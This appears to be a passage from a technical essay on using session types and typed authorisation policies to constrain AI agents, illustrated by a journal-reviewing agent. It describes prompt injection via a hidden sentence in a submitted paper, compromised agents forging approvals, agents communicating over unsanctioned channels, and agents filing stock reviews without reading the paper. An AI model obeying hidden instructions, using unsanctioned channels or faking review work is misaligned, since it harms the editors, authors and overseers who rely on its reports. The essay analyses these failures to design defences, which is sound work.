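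The result is relevant here because agents routinely create subjects when they launch sub-agents. The problem is still decidable if no command can create anything, because there are then only finitely many possible tables and an algorithm can search them all. It is also decidable if each command makes only one change to the table. The theorem is consistent with Ibrahim and Li's soundness result, which concerns the current graph and not every graph that future delegations could produce.

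A type system avoids the problem by asking something narrower. It asks whether a program's text follows certain rules, which are chosen so that an algorithm can decide the answer and so that every program that follows them is safe. The price, as with Haskell's `if`, is that some safe programs fail. Here is one, assuming a checker for a language with branches:

```
if test(x) then receive auth(reviewer) else continue
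send final as reviewer
```

This program is safe if `test(x)` is true for every input. To accept every safe program of this kind, the checker would have to work out what any `test` does, which is impossible in general.

This obstacle doesn't arise in the 2014 language, which has no loops, so a tool could in principle try every run of a given system. A practical agent language would have loops and new participants, so it would need the more cautious approach.

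### A check that no program can skip

A type checker can prove that a program always checks a permission before acting, even though it cannot predict whether the editor will revoke that permission while the program runs. This is the best reply to the objection that run-time decisions make static types useless.

Fournet, Gordon and Maffeis developed this idea in *A Type Discipline for Authorization Policies* (2007), with a system for reviewing conference papers among their examples. The policy is a set of logical rules. For the journal, one rule could be:

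```
Reviewer(V, P)  if  Reviewer(U, P) and Delegate(U, V, P)
```

This means that V may review paper P if U may review it and U has delegated it to V. Programs state facts as they run, and a programmer marks the places where something must follow from those facts:

```
editor       state   Reviewer(professor, paper117)
professor    state   Delegate(professor, student, paper117)
server       receive a report on paper117 from the student
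             require Reviewer(student, paper117)
             file the report
```

The checker accepts the server's program only if the requirement will hold whenever the program reaches it. The server can receive the facts in messages whose types record what the sender must already have established. Encryption keys have such types too, so successfully decrypting a message can be evidence of those facts.

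The guarantee holds even when an arbitrary untyped program, such as a language model or the rival, runs alongside the checked ones. The journal could therefore type-check its own server and the components that issue permissions, without checking the agents that send requests. This makes the first condition much easier to satisfy, at least for acts that the server carries out.

In this logic, facts only accumulate. The professor can add a delegation, but nobody can remove one. Swamy, Chen and Chugh (2010) dealt with changing policies in *Enforcing Stateful Authorization and Information Flow Policies in Fine*. Fine is a programming language whose types can refer to the current state of the permissions. Adapted to the journal and simplified, its approach looks like this:

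```
check        : (u, p, s)  →  proof that u may review p in state s, or refusal

revoke       : Current s  →  Current s2

sendVerdict  : proof that u may review p in state s
               and Current s
               →  sends the verdict, and returns Current s
```

`Current s` is a value that represents the current state of the permissions. Its type is affine, meaning that a program can use it at most once. Suppose the server checks the student's permission in state s, and the editor then revokes it. The `revoke` function uses up `Current s` and returns `Current s2`. The server still has the proof from its first check, but that proof is for state s and `sendVerdict` now requires one for s2. The server must check again, and this time it refuses the student.

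A program that leaves out the second check doesn't compile. This also prevents a permission from changing unnoticed between the check and the act, which could happen with an ordinary check. It works only if every change to the permissions goes through the typed functions. If an administrator edits the database directly, `Current s` no longer describes the real state. The same trusted server should therefore hold the state and perform the act. Only that server can reject a verdict sent just after its author lost permission.

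A published protocol may not require such a check. Mindgard, a security company, found an example in the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol. A proposal for long-running tasks included a sentence requiring servers to check, on each request about a task, whether the client has permission to access it. The published specification omits that sentence. A typed server library could still enforce the rule by requiring a proof of access for every function that reads, changes or cancels a task. A programmer who forgot the check would then get a compiler error.

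With a server of this kind, the second condition can be weaker. A revocation does not have to be a message in the agents' own protocol, as long as the server records it before carrying out the next act.

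## Acts outside the protocol and misuse within a role

The third condition is that everything an agent does must pass through a typed channel. Security engineers call this complete mediation, meaning that every route to a protected resource goes through the check. For example, a server can refuse a late verdict only if the verdict reaches it as a request.

The language of the 2014 theorem has no command for writing to a disk or starting another program. Applying the theorem to a real agent requires describing the agent as a set of sends and receives, and the theorem covers only what is in that description.

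### Routes that the description omits

Suppose the professor's agent and its sub-agent run on the same computer and share a folder. The agent saves the paper there, and the sub-agent opens it before receiving authorisation. In the typed programs, the sub-agent still waits for `auth2` before acting as reviewer. Both programs pass the type check because neither mentions the folder.

A designer can bring the folder into the description by treating it as another participant. In simplified form:

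```
Folder     put[folder+]?save(x).  get[folder+]!open(x). 0
```

Opening the file is now a receive on the channel `get`, so the sub-agent's program needs permission for it like any other receive. The check then covers the folder, but not the clipboard or any other route the designer forgot.

Some routes are hard to describe usefully in a protocol. A shell, which runs whatever command the agent types, could appear as a channel with one message, `run(Text)`, but permission to send that message would let the agent do anything its account can do. Fetching a web page can also send information, although it looks like reading. An agent can put text from a confidential paper into the address it requests, and the site's owner then receives that text.

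An omitted route can also invalidate conclusions about what each participant knows. In ZipperGen's diagnosis example, the two models make their first judgements without exchanging messages. If both could read the same file of notes, one might copy the other's diagnosis, and the workflow would look the same.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation had communicated over a channel nobody had sanctioned.

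Removing such routes is usually easier than describing them all. An operator can run the agent with no disk, no shell and no network except a connection to the monitor. The guarantee then depends on the operating system to enforce this isolation, and session types don't check the operating system. Even with perfect isolation, the agent can still send permitted messages, and a free-text report could contain the whole paper.

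### When one participant is compromised

*Combining behavioural types with security analysis* (Bartoletti, Castellani and colleagues, 2015) describes two assumptions behind the usual guarantees. The closed-network assumption is that outsiders can't interfere with a session's channels. The typed-world assumption is that every participant behaves as its type requires. Bartoletti and colleagues consider both too restrictive for real distributed systems.

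A participant is compromised if an attacker can use its privileges, including any that depend on its secret keys. It seems prudent to count an agent as compromised after a successful prompt injection, even if the attacker controls it only briefly and never obtains its keys.

Bhargavan, Corin and colleagues (2009) dropped both assumptions in *Cryptographic Protocol Synthesis and Verification for Multiparty Sessions*. They wrote a compiler that turns a session description into code for sending and receiving its messages, with cryptographic checks built in. An earlier compiler for a simpler language, which Corin, Deniélou and colleagues describe in *A Secure Compiler for Session Abstractions*, had the same aim of letting programmers assume that remote participants keep to their roles without having to trust those participants' code.

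Here is a session in which the professor must approve the agent's verdict `v`:

```
editor    → agent       paper(file)
agent     → professor   draft(v)
professor → agent       approve()    or   refuse()
agent     → editor      final(v)     or   decline()
```

In the generated code, messages carry authentication codes, short tags that only holders of a shared secret key can compute. When the professor approves the draft, the professor's code produces one tag for the agent and another for the editor. The editor's tag covers the session identifier, the step number and a hash of `v`. The agent must forward this tag with `final`, and the editor's code discards any `final` without a valid one.

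Bhargavan and colleagues prove a property called session integrity. Take all the messages that uncompromised participants send or accept during a run. These messages always fit together as parts of legal sessions, whatever the compromised participants do and even if the attacker also controls the network. Applied to this session, with the agent compromised, the theorem leaves the editor in the following position:

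| What the editor wants | With the agent compromised |
|---|---|
| A verdict arrives only after the professor has approved one | Holds |
| The verdict is the one the professor approved | Holds |
| Nobody can reuse a verdict from an earlier session | Holds |
| The paper stays confidential | Fails, because the agent has already received it |
| A verdict eventually arrives | Fails, because the agent can stop sending |
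| The verdict is a fair one | Never guaranteed |

The compiler has to reject some protocols to provide this protection. Suppose a reviewer sends acceptances to the editor and rejections straight to the author. A compromised reviewer could send both, and neither recipient could tell. Bhargavan and colleagues therefore require the alternative branches of a choice to involve the same roles. A separate type checker verifies the generated code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

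The protection also depends on who holds the keys. If the professor gives the agent the professor's own key, the agent can produce the professor's tags, and an attacker who compromises either the professor or the agent has compromised both.

### Which decisions depend on whom

*A Type Discipline for Authorization in Distributed Systems* (Fournet, Gordon and Maffeis, 2007) starts from the authorisation policy instead. Its example is an online music shop, where a user sends an order to a proxy, which signs a message telling the shop to deliver the song. The policy permits a download if the proxy has registered the user and the user has ordered the song.

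An attacker who takes over the proxy can sign for a song that the user never ordered. The shop then wrongly concludes that the user ordered it, although under the policy only the user can establish this. Fournet and colleagues count this as a fault in the implementation. They accept the risk that an attacker who takes over the user's own account can also place a false order, because the policy makes the download depend on the user.

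Their general rule is that an honest participant may make a wrong decision only if the attacker has compromised someone the decision depends on under the policy. The test assumes that the attacker has the secrets of some set of participants and that the policy treats anything they might state as true. For every such set, all decisions by the remaining participants must still follow from the policy. A type checker can establish this by checking each participant's code only once, with some extra conditions for each set of compromised participants.

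For the journal, the policy could be:

```
CanFile(V, P)   if   editor says Reviewer(professor, P)
                and  professor says Approve(V, P)
```

Suppose the professor approves verdicts by pressing a button in the agent's app, and the agent sends the journal a signed note that the professor has approved. A compromised agent could forge the note, although the policy doesn't mention the agent. The journal can repair this by having the professor's own device sign the approval, which has the same effect as the editor's tag in the session above. Alternatively, it can add a rule to the policy:

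```
agent controls (professor says Approve(V, P))
```

The journal therefore accepts the agent's claim that the professor has approved a verdict. In the music example, a rule of this kind makes the system safe by the paper's definition, whichever participants the attacker compromises, but it doesn't stop any forged orders. The rule is useful because a professor who reads the policy can see that the agent is able to approve verdicts in the professor's name, and can object.

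### The right message with the wrong meaning

Bartoletti and colleagues describe a cash machine that follows its protocol but tells the bank that a user has deposited 10 less than the real amount. The session types accept this because the machine sends a number where the protocol requires one.

One remedy is to add matching assertions to the programs. The user's program records the amount at the start, the bank's program records it at the end, and the two must agree. This works because it only requires two numbers to be equal. The fourth condition requires more than equality, since the role in the type has to match what the principal granted. The editor granted permission to review a paper, and nobody can write an equation for what counts as reviewing it.

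More expressive types can still capture parts of the editor's intention, and they do best when the agent reviews the wrong paper.

### A reviewer role used on another paper

Suppose the editor appoints the agent to review paper 117, and the agent sends a verdict on paper 118. Under the rules of Ghilezan and colleagues, a separate channel for each paper prevents this. But if the journal handles all its papers over one long-running connection, permission to act as reviewer on that connection covers every paper.

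The journal could then put the paper's number into the protocol. *Statically Verified Refinements for Multiparty Protocols* (Zhou, Ferreira and colleagues, 2020) adds predicates to global types. In its main example, a guessing game with three players, the first player gives the second a secret number below 100 and a limit on the number of guesses, and the third tries to guess the number. The second player may send `win` only if the guess equals the secret. The paper's tool, Session⋆, generates an interface for each role, written in the programming language F⋆. The F⋆ compiler uses an automatic solver to check the predicates before the program runs, so a program that could send `win` after a wrong guess doesn't compile.

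In simplified notation, the journal's protocol might contain:

```
editor   → reviewer : appoint(n : int)
reviewer → editor   : final(m : int {m = n}, report : Text)
```

If the number `m` comes from a language model, its value isn't known at compile time, so the program must compare `m` with `n` and send the verdict only if they match. Without that comparison, the program fails the compiler's check.

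A programmer can easily forget such a comparison. The conference server in *A Type Discipline for Authorization Policies* keeps a list of who may review which paper. When a report arrives, the server looks for an entry that matches both the reviewer and the paper. If the programmer matched only the reviewer, anyone appointed to review one paper could file a report on another. The type checker rejects that version of the server.

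But these checks compare only numbers. An agent could send a report about paper 118 and label it 117, and the solver cannot determine which paper the text is about.

The agent might also use confidential results from paper 117 when it judges paper 118. The numbers are then correct, but some of the content comes from the wrong paper. *Session Types for Access and Information Flow Control* (Capecchi, Castellani and colleagues, 2010) addresses this by giving security levels to data and participants. A participant may not receive data above its own level, and a message may not depend on data above the message's level.

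In their version of the bookshop example, the seller lends its role to a bank so that only the bank receives the customer's card number. The bank then tells the seller whether the card is valid. The types would normally forbid this answer because it depends on a secret number, so the customer's message includes explicit permission to lower the number's security level (declassification).

The journal could give its two papers separate levels, neither above the other. A verdict at the level of paper 118 then can't depend on paper 117. If the agent puts both papers into one model call, the result carries both levels, and the checker rejects it as a verdict on either paper. So the agent has to make a separate call for each paper, which is a sensible precaution anyway. But Capecchi and colleagues assume a finite set of levels, so a journal that receives new papers every day would need an extension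 of their system.

These types also catch leaks in which no confidential text is copied. Suppose the agent sends the author "Thanks" if it intends to accept the paper and "Thank you" if it intends to reject it. The choice of words depends on a confidential verdict, so the program fails the check. Bartoletti and colleagues show that the rule is strict enough to reject a program that receives a secret and then sends any public message, even one that is always the same, because the message reveals that the secret has arrived. This strictness causes trouble, since the author can't learn the verdict unless the designer declassifies it. The designer must decide when to declassify it and how much to release, and the checker doesn't test whether those decisions are right.

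### A verdict on an unread paper

Like the rival described earlier, an authorised agent can receive a paper and reply with a stock report, because the reviewer's local type doesn't require the agent to read the paper.

With Session⋆, the journal could require the verdict to include a hash of the file. The hash would show that some program had processed the file, but any program can do that without understanding the text. The editor could also require the first sentence of a randomly chosen page, but an agent could copy that sentence and ignore the rest.

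Information-flow types can prove that one value does not depend on another. If a checker can show that the report doesn't depend on the paper, as it could with the stock report, the journal knows that the review is worthless. But the journal needs proof that the report reflects the paper's content, and dependence is too weak a test for that. A program that adds the paper's length to a stock report makes the report depend on the paper. A checker would also treat the report as dependent if the program passed the paper to a language model, even if the paper had no effect on the model's answer.

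Somebody therefore has to read the report and judge whether it engages with the paper's argument. Another model could do this for the editor, but the protocol would check only that its judgement had the right type, as with the report, and not whether the judgement was correct.

### An authorised agent that obeys a stranger

A confused deputy is a program that has authority and uses it for someone who has none. The journal's reviewing agent becomes one if the author hides a sentence in the paper telling reviewers to recommend acceptance, and the agent complies. The agent has permission to act as reviewer, `accept` is a legal message, and the paper number is correct.

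The music proxy can be tricked in the same way. An attacker who has the user's key can send the proxy a false order, which the proxy's correct, well-typed code then signs. Fournet and colleagues accept this because the policy already makes the download depend on the user. If the journal applied their rule strictly to a language-model agent, the policy would have to list everyone whose text might influence the agent, including the author. Few editors would accept a policy that lets authors approve their own papers, so writing the dependency down would at least expose the problem.

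Predicates can limit what a hidden instruction achieves. The protocol can require the verdict to go to the editor who sent the paper and to match the text the professor approved. The instruction then can't redirect the report or replace an approved verdict, but it can still influence the draft the professor reads.

Capecchi and colleagues designed their levels for confidentiality. Bartoletti and colleagues describe its counterpart, integrity, which requires that untrusted parties not affect trusted data. The journal could mark the paper as untrusted and forbid it to influence the recipient, the paper number or the choice of tool, much as ELBA's policy did with untrusted data.

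The verdict itself can't be free of the author's influence, because the author is supposed to influence it by writing a good paper. A convincing proof and a hidden command are both text in the same file, and they affect the verdict through the same variable. An information-flow type can record that the verdict depends on that file, but a reader has to judge whether the agent was persuaded by the paper's argument or obeyed a command hidden in it. The professor can make that judgement when approving the draft, but only by reading the paper as well.

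### Role and purpose

The editor appoints a reviewer to get an honest opinion of the paper, but a protocol role specifies only the messages. Predicates and security levels narrow the role, which rules out some ways of misusing it. They can't rule out every misuse, because an honest opinion and a dishonest one can consist of the same words.

Fournet and colleagues say their first system has a similar limit and does not "solve" authorisation. People still have to review the policy by hand, choose carefully which facts to state as true in the programs, and mark the actions that need protection. If the policy is permissive enough, every program counts as safe. For example, if the journal's policy allowed anyone to review anything, the rival's program would pass every check.

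A narrow guarantee can still limit the damage. Suppose a hidden sentence gives the author complete control of the agent. With mediation and signed approvals, the agent can still draft one bad verdict on one paper, but it can't open other submissions, appoint the author's friends, file a second verdict or bypass the professor. An author who controlled an agent with the professor's password could do all of these.

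The value of this guarantee depends on the worst act the protocol still allows. A bad verdict is tolerable if an editor can read it and ask for another. A leak is harder to undo, and an agent could put confidential material in a report's free-text field, exposing it to anyone allowed to read the report. If an agent's role allows it to send `run(Text)` to an unrestricted shell, the guarantee puts almost no limit on what the agent can do.

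The limit also applies to each session separately. If one agent reviews 500 papers, a hidden sentence that works on it once will probably work again, so the journal could receive 500 bad verdicts, each from a well-typed session. A professor who has to approve them may soon stop reading closely. The reply is therefore persuasive for roles with a few specific messages whose effects someone can inspect and reverse, but only if the journal also limits how many sessions depend on the same agent.
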